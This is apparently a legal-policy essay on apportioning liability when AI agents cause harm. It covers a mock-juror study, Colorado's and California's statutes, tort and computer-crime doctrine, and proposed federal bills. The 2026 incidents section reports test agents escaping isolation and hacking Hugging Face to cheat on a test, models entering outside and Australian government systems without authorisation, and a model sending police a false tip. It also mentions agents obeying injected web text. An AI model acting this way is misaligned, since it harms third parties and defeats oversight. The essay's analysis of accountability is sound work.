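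A jury cannot assign a percentage to an AI system, so real verdicts do not show whether jurors would want to. Nguyen and colleagues investigated this in a mock juror experiment published in November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented stories about unintended harm. In every story the victim lost $100,000.

- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice and shares them, and an unknown scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
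- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan, adds a fast that his friend suggested, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers.
- An agent wipes a shop's data from a shared server, in the scenario behind the file-deletion case.

The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system and the system itself. In the second phase, the researchers explained that the system was not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. In the third phase, they taught each participant two apportionment rules and asked for another division, while an on-screen calculator converted the percentages into dollars.

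About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story, most often in those about the novel and the deleted data, where the company had helped cause the harm. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting the shop's data without checking, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the system 35% but reasoned that it could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it to.

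In the second phase, these people had to reassign the system's share to the other parties. One of them had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system, then changed this to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. Nguyen and colleagues judge in two ways whether blame "leaked" from the system to someone other than the company.

Under their absolute measure, the company should take over its system's entire share of the blame, which would have raised the company's share by 15 points to 55%. It rose to only 47%, so 8 points leaked, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user. Under the proportional measure, the participant should scale up the other three shares until they add up to 100%. The company's 40% then becomes 40 ÷ 85, or 47%, which is what the participant chose. The other two figures also match, so nothing leaked. A second participant,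 who had started from the same four figures, ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, which is a leak by either measure.

By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 73% of the 97 cases in which a participant had blamed the AI system in a story. The proportional measure cannot be calculated for two of those cases, because the system had received all the blame. Blame leaked by that measure in 27% of the other 95.

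The higher figure depends on a debatable assumption, though the law does treat employers that way. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the court added an employee's 19% of the fault to the employer's own 45%, which put the employer above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

The lower figure can miss serious leaks. Suppose a juror gives the AI system 65%, the victim 20%, the user 15% and the company nothing. Scaling up the remaining shares to 100% puts the whole loss on the victim and the user, and the proportional measure records no leak. Both figures may also include changes jurors would have made anyway, since the experiment had no group that divided the fault again without learning that the system could not bear any.

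In the third phase, two-thirds of the participants learned a rule with a cut-off, such as contributory negligence or a 51% threshold for joint liability. The researchers tested whether these participants would adjust their percentages to get the victim more money. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned about it. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but together the rules raised the chance of an answer on the victim's side of the cut-off by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

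None of those who crossed a cut-off and gave a reason mentioned the legal rule or its effect on the damages. One raised the company's share in the novel case from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story. Another reduced the shop owner's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word.

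These participants were not typical jurors. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken part in online studies before. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 did not finish it. Participants read a paragraph about each case, heard no witnesses and did not deliberate. They also knew more about the money than some real jurors may, because Colorado's statute forbids judges to tell a jury the effect of its split between defendants.

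Many participants' answers were not close to a cut-off, so the third phase tested some rules only weakly. Among those who learned contributory negligence, only 14 of 58 answers had put the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, where a change to zero seemed most likely. In 2012 research that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, Eli Best and John Donohue found that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would bar recovery. The rule may have caused this difference, though their comparison does not prove it.

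The participants were also hard on victims, giving the owner of the deleted data an average of 41% of the fault in the second phase. He had managed the shared server and ignored two emails recommending a free backup, which makes him more blameworthy than the supplier, but 10% of the fault for having no backup may still be too low.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability wherever careless deployers and users of generative AI together cause an indivisible harm. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some pollution cases. Under this rule, the supplier could collect $90,000 from the developer even if the business was insolvent. The experiment offers some evidence that jurors would not invent fault to make a rich company pay. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the rule could burden small AI companies and slow innovation.

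The proposal would not help when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 24% of the cases where participants had blamed the system. It also offers little to a solvent user, because the developer could still claim back the user's share, including any part that a jury had really meant for the software.

### Colorado's rule for automated decisions

Colorado has chosen almost the opposite approach for one kind of AI case. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions from that date on. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* describes the new framework as much narrower.

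Its liability rule, section 6-1-1707, covers lawsuits under state anti-discrimination law in which an automated system materially influenced a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or essential government services. The court allocates relative fault between the developer and the "deployer," the business that relies on the system for its decisions, such as an employer with a hiring tool. The comparable party in the file-deletion case is the business that used the agent.

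Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%. The section leaves joint and several liability in place where existing law permits it, but creates no new right to collect the whole sum from either of them. It also gives the court no new power to assign part of the fault to the applicant.

The developer is liable only if the employer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised, documented, configured or agreed to by contract. A general chatbot falls outside the statute if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. This gives developers a reason to describe their systems' purposes narrowly.

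Developers and deployers also cannot undo the split by contract. A clause is void if it makes one company cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination, with an exception for developers whose system the deployer used in an unintended way. Both companies may still insure themselves. Nguyen and colleagues expected developers and deployers to negotiate their shares, which Colorado has partly ruled out in these cases.

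An agent that clears storage does not decide on anyone's job or loan, so the supplier could not use section 6-1-1707. The supplier's claim would come under Colorado's general several liability statute if the lost records count as property.

### Evidence for each party's share

A court still needs a way to arrive at figures such as 50%, 40% and 10%. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, jurors weigh the nature of each party's conduct, including its awareness of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm, but they do not have to calculate anything. But an AI system is easier to investigate than a human wrongdoer, because experts can put it back in the same situation and see what it does.

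They would start with the logs. A good log contains the user's instruction, the system prompt, the model version, the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. The developer looks more at fault if the agent opened a folder with the supplier's name on it and deleted the contents anyway, while the business looks more at fault if it had switched off an approval setting. The agent's explanation afterwards is much weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what it did.

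Colorado's new act requires developers of covered systems to keep version identifiers and lists of changes for three years. Those records help experts identify the right model, but the act does not expressly require the developer to keep a working copy of it. If the developer has retired that version, nobody may be able to repeat the task.

If the model is still available, the experts can restore a copy of the server and give the agent the same instruction many times. Twenty runs would not be enough, because an agent that deletes the wrong files 4% of the time will get through them without a mistake about 44% of the time (0.96<sup>20</sup>). The experts can then change one thing at a time. Suppose they count the following losses in 10,000 runs of each version, with invented numbers:

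| | No confirmation step | Confirmation step |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | 400 | 200 |
| Clear instruction | 100 | 50 |

Adding the confirmation step first prevents 200 losses, and a clear instruction then prevents another 150. In the opposite order, the clear instruction prevents 300 and the step only 50. The developer's contribution depends on which change comes first. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each party's contribution over the possible orders. It assigns 125 of the 350 preventable losses to the developer and 225 to the business, or about 36% and 64%.

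This looks more exact than it is. The experts have to guess how often the employee would have read the confirmation screen before clicking "yes", although records of how quickly the employee approved earlier requests would help. The result also measures causation, not fault. A jury could reasonably assign the developer more than 36% if the developer's own tests had revealed the danger and the step was cheap. The supplier's 10% share is inexact too. A backup would not have prevented any deletions but could have avoided most of the $100,000 loss, and neither fact leads directly to 10%.

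The experts could also give the task to another company's agent. If that agent was already available at the time and hardly ever deletes the wrong files, the supplier has good evidence that a safer design was possible. Testing the same model with a stricter filter is a cleaner comparison because only the filter changes. For copied text, the equivalent test would use a model trained without the copied work, as in Cohen's clean room, but training one would rarely be affordable.

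If every agent on the market deletes files about equally often, the business's instruction starts to look like the main problem. The developer could still be at fault, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Judge Learned Hand made this point in 1932, in a case about tugs that had no working radios to receive storm warnings.

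## Applying the doctrines to harmful actions by AI agents

In most of the cases so far, an AI system produced words, pictures or music, and the harm came when people read, believed or circulated them. An AI agent can do harm before anyone reads its output, because the user states a goal and the agent picks the steps, one of which may delete a file, spend money or enter someone else's computer. The victim is often a third party, and possibly no human intended or even imagined the harmful step.

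Courts have decided very few cases about harmful actions by AI agents, so lawyers have to argue from rules made for songs, websites and cars. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

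### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incidents happened during developers' own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to do so. The agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and counted about 17,000 actions. OpenAI confirmed five days later that the agents were its own. The research group METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents broke in to cheat on the test, according to *Media Monitor*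 (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own security tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. It blamed a configuration mistake that had left some tests connected to the internet. By late September it had disclosed four such incidents.

That month OpenAI apologised for another case. The company wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation in June. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare statistics. The agents did not reach individual medical records, but the government heard nothing for almost three months, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig,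 2026). In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In all these cases the developer was also the deployer and the user. It chose the model, the task, the safeguards and the permissions, so it has no customer to blame. It may still dispute responsibility with other companies, because the organisation that an agent breaks into may face claims from its own customers over weak security. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* lists the breached company among the possible defendants, along with the agent's creator and its deployer. But the main dispute in a test incident would be whether the developer did anything legally wrong. The file-deletion case raises that question too, along with how to divide responsibility between the developer that built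 the agent and the business that told it to free up storage.

### Control over the act

The Munich court attributes a copy to whoever has control over the act, and a company keeps that control unless the user provokes the output. No court seems to have extended this copyright test to agents, but its reasoning is easy to apply to them. Suppose a user tells an agent to "free up storage" and it deletes files. The instruction is very open-ended, and the developer trained the agent to finish such tasks, gave it the ability to delete and let it do so without asking. By the court's reasoning, the deletion is the developer's act.

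The training goal is the design choice that matters most here. If training rewarded the model for freeing space and did not penalize it for deleting files that somebody needed, the developer in effect specified the wrong task, and the business could not have known that.

The comparison with song lyrics fails because the unlawfulness had a different source. OpenAI's model already contained the lyrics, whereas nothing in the agent's training concerned the supplier. Deleting old files is lawful and usually welcome. It was wrong in this case because some of the files belonged to somebody else, and only the business knew that. The business had also given the agent access to the server. A court would have to decide whether giving access is a form of control. The copyright cases never had to consider this, because a chatbot can reproduce lyrics without access to the user's systems.

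Control can also move during a task. Suppose the agent lists the folders it is about to delete, and an employee tells it to keep the invoices and remove the rest. The employee is now steering the result much as the judges in the Suno case described. A developer could therefore shift responsibility to its users by adding confirmation screens, even if it knows that most people click through them. A court could avoid this bad outcome by looking at what the screen showed. The developer designs the screen, and the employee has a real choice if it lists items such as "supplier records, 41 GB", but very little choice if it only displays "Proceed?"

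### Where the harmful part came from

Deleting a file doesn't publish anything, so the developer could hardly use Section 230 as a defense against the supplier's claim. That claim would rest on a duty to build a safe agent, like the duty in the Speed Filter case.

The material contribution test may still help a court analyze the facts, because applying it means identifying the source of the harmful part. Here, the agent made the harmful choice to delete the supplier's folder, since the business asked only for more space and never mentioned that folder. If the business had told the agent to delete everything in a folder called "Archive" that contained the supplier's records, the business would have made the harmful choice itself. The relevant design decision is how much discretion the agent's permissions allow. An agent permitted to delete only the folders a user names can contribute much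 less harm of its own.

Some actions consist of words, and the statute could matter directly for those. Suppose a customer's agent, rather than a developer's test model, sends the police a false tip about a neighbour. If the customer dictated the accusation, the agent only delivered it, and the developer has a reasonable claim to immunity. If the customer asked the agent to do something about the noise next door and the agent invented a burglary, the developer supplied the false part and should lose the immunity.

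The test is of limited use beyond that, because it only determines who lacks a defence. The supplier would still need a separate ground for making the developer pay. The test also doesn't help a court rank the parties when a stranger contributes to the harm. For example, an agent may delete files because it treats a stranger's text on a web page or in an email as an instruction. The stranger wrote the text, the user let the agent read it, and the developer built an agent that follows what it reads, so all three contributed.

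### A safer agent

Product liability fits agents better than chatbots in one respect. An agent's deletion of data is not an idea or an expression, so most of the dispute in *Garcia* about separating design from words does not arise.

The supplier can also describe a safer design without much trouble. A confirmation step is one. Another is a delay, under which the agent moves files to a holding area and erases them 30 days later. In the invented figures used before, one task in 5,000 ends in a loss of $100,000, an expected loss of $20 per task. Suppose that the delay would save the files in nine accidents out of ten, and that the extra storage costs $2 per task. The probability of a loss falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002, so the comparison is

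$2 < (0.0002 − 0.00002) × $100,000 = $18

and the design without the delay is defective. A confirmation step on top of it would halve the remaining $2 of expected loss for 50 cents, so it would still be worth having, though the case for it is much weaker than before. The developer has a fair reply about usefulness, because the customer asked for more space and a holding area does not free any for a month.

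A third possibility is to limit the agent's permissions. The agent could start out able to read files but not delete them, and the business would have to grant it more access. If this limit made the agent nearly useless, the developer should have expected customers to turn off the restriction and could not easily call that misuse. A better training goal is much harder to prove as an alternative, because the supplier would need to show what a differently trained model would have done on that server. Lawyers for victims will therefore probably concentrate on delays and permissions, even where the training was the deeper fault.

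The doctrine is of little help to the supplier because of the type of loss. American courts may not treat the records as property, and the EU's new directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The doctrine also fits test incidents badly. Under the directive, a manufacturer has a defence if it never released the product, and OpenAI had not sold anyone the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face would have had a stronger claim in ordinary negligence, where the relevant design choices would be the reduced safeguards and the quality of the isolation.

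### Helping a user who has done nothing on purpose

Secondary liability requires that the developer helped someone else commit a wrong. The business in the file-deletion case was at most careless. It had no plan for the developer to join, and after *Taamneh* and *Cox* an American court would look for something close to deliberate participation. The supplier would therefore recover nothing from the developer through secondary liability, whatever the developer had left out of the design.

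The doctrine becomes relevant when a user tells an agent to break into a computer. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) says courts are then likely to see the agent as a tool and the user as the hacker. The developer's liability depends on which features it built and how it promoted them. An agent sold for getting into other people's accounts would resemble Grokster's software. The claim against the developer is much weaker if a general agent should have refused the request and didn't, because the developer only failed to prevent the break-in.

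Many cases fall between a deliberate attack and an accident. A user may tell an agent to find a competitor's prices "by whatever means" and not ask how it did so, even if it broke into the competitor's systems. Alston & Bird think the outcome would depend on how foreseeable the break-in was and whether the user had deliberately avoided finding out. If a court decided that the user had committed a wrong, it could then consider whether the developer had helped. Otherwise, secondary liability would again not apply.

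### Employees, contractors and a hired crane

Many people find an employer's vicarious liability a natural model for AI agents, since companies buy them to do work that staff used to do. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hired human writers would be liable for their mistakes, and Schneier sees no reason to let it escape liability by using software instead.

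Schneier's example is Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case is a good example of a deployer having to answer for its software, but it does not show that a careful deployer would have had to pay. The tribunal based its ruling on negligence, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its website accurate.

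In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. This law does not clearly cover software. *Legal Framework for AI Agent Liability Remains Undefined*, a summary of an analysis by the law firm Venable, calls this a critical gap. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

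Vicarious liability normally makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee committed. An instrument cannot commit a wrong, so if the software is treated as one, the employer has nothing to answer for. A court could get round this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. For the supplier's records, the answer is clearly yes, because a clerk who wiped another company's files without asking anybody would have been careless.

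German law is closer to a solution. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, a business is liable for unlawful damage done by someone it has given a task, even if that person was not at fault. The business can avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the person with care. A court might reasonably expect a business to pick a well-tested AI agent and check its work. However, the section applies to people, so a court would have to extend it to AI agents by analogy.

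If a court treats the agent like an employee, it must also decide who the employer is. Schneier's answer is the deployer, but this is less obvious when a business rents the agent from a developer. The House of Lords decided a similar question in 1946, after a harbour authority in Liverpool hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores. The driver carelessly injured a man. The stevedores could tell the driver which cargo to move but not how to work the crane, and the driver testified that he took no orders from anybody. Although the hire contract said he was the stevedores' servant, the Lords held the harbour authority liable because it was still his employer for this purpose.

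The business that asked for more storage resembles the stevedores because it chose the job, while the agent's method came from the developer's training and default permissions. On this reasoning, the developer is liable, and a clause in its terms making the user responsible would not change that for the supplier. The result would differ if the business had written detailed working instructions for the agent or chosen its permissions one by one. It would also differ for a downloaded model, whose developer is like a crane owner who has sold the crane and no longer employs the driver.

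Employers are also usually not liable for an employee who has abandoned the job to pursue some purpose of their own. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not count as abandoning the job, because the agents were still working on the test, and an employee who uses a forbidden method is often still doing the job. But vicarious liability would not cover an agent that developed an aim unconnected with any task, which is the situation that worries safety researchers most.

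A draft bill called the AI AGENT Act would borrow a different idea from agency law, the duty of loyalty. It would require agents to act transparently and in the user's best interest, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). That may be good for users, but it would not protect the supplier. The agent that deleted the supplier's records was arguably loyal to the user, because it was trying to free up space as the user had asked.

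### The gap in computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American law against hacking. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. A person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would probably have committed a crime. But nobody can prosecute the agents, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended them to enter Hugging Face. The staff did intend them to hack, but only targets inside the test, where OpenAI had given permission.

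Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who said that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might then hold nobody responsible. This problem affects victims as well as prosecutors, because the Act lets a victim sue for damages only over a violation, and there is no violation without the required intent.

One clause of the Act, however, requires only recklessness about the damage. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be reckless if it tests a highly capable model on hacking tasks with the model's safeguards disabled and some connection to the outside. They also cite two cases in which software did harm that its sender had not planned. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military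 computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a claim proceed over a remote software update that had accidentally damaged a car's system.

The reply closes only part of the gap. The clause requires only recklessness about the damage, but it still applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged what it would do there, and Porsche meant its update to reach the car. Neither case resolves the argument OpenAI would make, that it never meant its agents to reach Hugging Face at all.

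A prosecutor who cannot prove knowledge could try wilful blindness, the doctrine that a defendant who deliberately avoids confirming a suspicion counts as knowing. Alston & Bird expect it to matter when a company uses highly capable agents and avoids asking how they get their results. They also think intent is hardest to prove when there have been no similar incidents before. The lack of earlier incidents was a better argument in early July than it is now, and a company that runs a similar test in 2027 with the same weaknesses will have trouble claiming that it suspected nothing. Even so, Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden.

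Another reply is that AI companies can be liable under laws other than hacking law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that civil courts could hold AI companies to account under both state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This seems right, so Weil's warning is too broad if it covers careless companies. Hugging Face would not have to prove intent in a negligence claim, although it might have to argue about whether its losses were purely financial. But if a developer took every reasonable precaution and its agent still broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would normally have no claim in negligence. Weil is close to right there, and people who think the hospital should be compensated have to argue for strict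 liability.

The courts have gone further with agents that do what their users ask. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent entered customers' Amazon accounts with their passwords and consent, even after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, treating the agent's visits under the ordinary rules on computer access. But Independent Tribune reports that an appeals court ruled on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Act. So a company might not violate the Act even if it intends its agent to enter an account, at least when the account holder has agreed.

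British law has a similar gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the offender must know that the act is unauthorised. German prosecutors might find intent easier to prove, because of the less demanding standard already described.

None of this helps the supplier. The business had given the agent access to the server, so there was no break-in, and nobody intended to destroy anything.

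### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) want to fill the gap by amending the hacking law. They announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would make both developers and "operators" civilly and criminally liable. An operator is whoever runs the agent, which in the file-deletion case is the business.

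*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of the rules. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it did not put reasonable safeguards in place even though it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

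These rules are much harder on developers. They hold a developer to a negligence standard, "should have known," while an operator must actually have known. Hawley described the two more evenly, speaking of reckless design by companies and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call. Recklessness is normally harder to prove than negligence, and the difference could decide a case like Hugging Face. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring that ability, so under a negligence rule the only dispute would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. Under a recklessness rule, a prosecutor would also have to show that OpenAI had consciously ignored the risk.

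The bill is narrow because the only design choice that counts under it is the safeguard against hacking. An agent that deletes files on a server it was allowed to use has not hacked anything, so the supplier would gain nothing. Murphy said that executives could also face jail under the bill if their products cause damage, which is a severe penalty for what may amount to carelessness.

Ohm's suggestions to the subcommittee overlap with the bill. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Ohm would also hold both strictly liable if the attack causes death or serious physical injury.

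### Liability without carelessness

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in early October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm by their agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Most importantly, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Of the two federal proposals, only this one fully answers Weil.

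Under a rule of that kind, the developer's design choices would not affect whether it owes the victim anything. The supplier would have to show that the agent caused the loss and that the law covers lost business records, but it would not have to describe a delay or confirmation step the developer could have added. The design choices would matter if the developer then tried to recover part of the money from the business, because a court would have to compare the missing confirmation step with the vague instruction.

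People often defend strict liability by comparing AI with dangerous animals. Tucker reports that Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who had left the cage unlocked, although he was unsure whether the comparison fits today's models. Leaving the cage unlocked is negligence. The usual American rule for tigers is stricter, and the owner must pay for injuries even if the tiger escaped despite an excellent lock. Trahan's draft is closer to this rule, while the Hawley–Murphy bill is closer to Nelson's example of negligence.

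The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, has published a model bill that would apply the rule for ultra-hazardous activities only when the most powerful systems cause a catastrophe. The group argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few laboratories hold the records of design, training and safety decisions. That argument also supports strict liability for smaller accidents, since the supplier would have the same trouble getting those records.

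For lesser harms, another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) relies on product liability. The developer counts as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable, and contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses are void. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, places less liability on deployers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, they can be liable if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. The business in the file-deletion case did neither, so under that rule the developer would be liable if the agent was defective. The business would not be liable for its vague instruction unless another law applied.

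### What developers say

Developers have been careful in public. Hawley invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the September hearing, but Altman declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that it would work with Hawley and others on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but it neither supported nor opposed the bill in that statement. No large developer seems to have attacked either federal proposal by name. At the hearing, the open resistance came from Republican senators such as Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, who worried that the United States would fall behind China.

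Developers' objections in court would apply to both proposals. OpenAI has argued that it should not pay for a crime its user chose to commit. It could add that it does not know what is on a customer's server and does not set the customer's permissions, so holding it liable even when it took reasonable care would make it an insurer of other people's decisions. This argument is good in the file-deletion case but fails in the test incidents, where the developer made all the decisions.

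Strict liability would be hardest on companies that publish their models' weights, because they cannot add a confirmation step to a copy on someone else's computer or stop a customer from removing one. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. Even without a ban, a small company that had to pay for harm caused by every agent built on its free model might well stop publishing.

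Neither the Hawley–Murphy bill nor Trahan's draft seems to have reached a vote by early December. Reports differ on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill had been introduced by early October. LaCasse described plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had already done so.

### California's rule, already in force

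California has passed a much smaller reform. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Alston & Bird interpret this as a policy judgment that responsibility should stay with the people and organisations that design, use and benefit from AI. The rule applies to civil cases and does not change federal criminal law.

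The law does not divide responsibility between the developer and the business. Neither could use the excuse that the agent did it, but each could still blame the other and contest causation and foreseeability. A supplier in California would therefore still have to prove negligence or a defect. The law does, however, keep the agent from becoming an absent party to which a jury might assign part of the blame. The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows that the risk of juries doing so is realistic.

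The rule also restricts developers less than it seems to. A developer may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it may argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent would do. Because the two arguments use much of the same evidence, a judge will have to allow the second while keeping the first from the jury, and the line between them will probably depend on details. The claim that nobody could have expected an agent to delete files when asked to free up space, for example, is an argument about foreseeability, though a weak one. Colorado's rule for automated decisions goes further by requiring a court to divide fault between developer and deployer, but it does not cover agents that delete files.

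### The White House and existing law

The Trump administration does not want new safety rules and relies instead on the threat of lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September, "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable." David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also considers existing liability law more effective than new regulation. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to report incidents immediately and remedy the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

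The rule Bessent described is not US law. Under existing law, creators are liable in some cases, users in others, and sometimes nobody is. An executive order of 2 June directs the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, but the president cannot remove the Act's intent requirement by order. If the administration really wants creators to be liable for whatever they build, its position is closer to Trahan's draft than to current law.

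Waiting to legislate has some merit. Negligence law already covers careless developers and careless users, and it adjusts as agents improve. Ohm praised the common law for this flexibility, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. A statute written around the hacking incidents of 2026 might fit the next kind of accident badly, as the Hawley–Murphy bill already fails to fit the deletion of the supplier's records.

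But courts can adapt the law only if somebody brings a case, and Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor*. Victims also have to find out what happened to them before they can sue. State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only the most serious incidents, such as those with more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose what its agents had done. Two of the first three organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice until Anthropic told them.

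## What each liability rule gives developers and users reason to spend

Damages do not bring back the supplier's records, and they can protect other servers only if the prospect of paying them leads someone to spend money on prevention beforehand. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how legal rules create this incentive, mostly for cars, trains and factories, and their main ideas also apply to AI agents.

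### The cheapest cost avoider

One idea is that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". D'Antoni and Tabbach credit the idea to the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (2013). A party that bears the whole cost of an accident will take a precaution exactly when the precaution costs less than the accident.

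*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposes that a court decide only which party is better placed to weigh a precaution against the expected loss and act on the result. The court would not apply the Hand formula itself. This is attractive for AI because a judge would not have to work out what a differently trained agent would have done.

People still disagree about who the cheapest cost avoider is. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (2024) argues that a brokerage using a general-purpose model can prevent breaches of securities law more easily than the developer. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers developers the cheapest avoiders of catastrophes caused by the most advanced models. Both could be right, because a broker knows the securities rules but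 cannot test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, added a distinction between how carefully people act and how much they do. Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing, so he has no reason to consider the accidents that even careful driving causes when he decides how much to drive. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes, so he drives less. For businesses, the effect works through prices. Under negligence, careful taxi firms owe nothing for their remaining accidents, so they charge too little and people take too many taxis. Shavell also proved that if victims can prevent accidents too, no liability rule gets everyone's level of activity right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

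### One agent and 10,000 users

Suppose a developer rents an agent to 10,000 businesses. Each business has a 1% chance per year of a deletion that costs a third party $100,000, so the expected losses are $10 million a year. A confirmation step costs the developer $2 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.2%. Each user can also spend $300 a year checking the agent's plans, which halves the remaining chance. These figures are also invented, and this confirmation step works better than the earlier one.

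| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| User checks only | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Confirmation step only | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Both | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here. Adding the checks to the step is worse than the step alone, because the checks would cost $3 million and prevent only $1 million of further losses.

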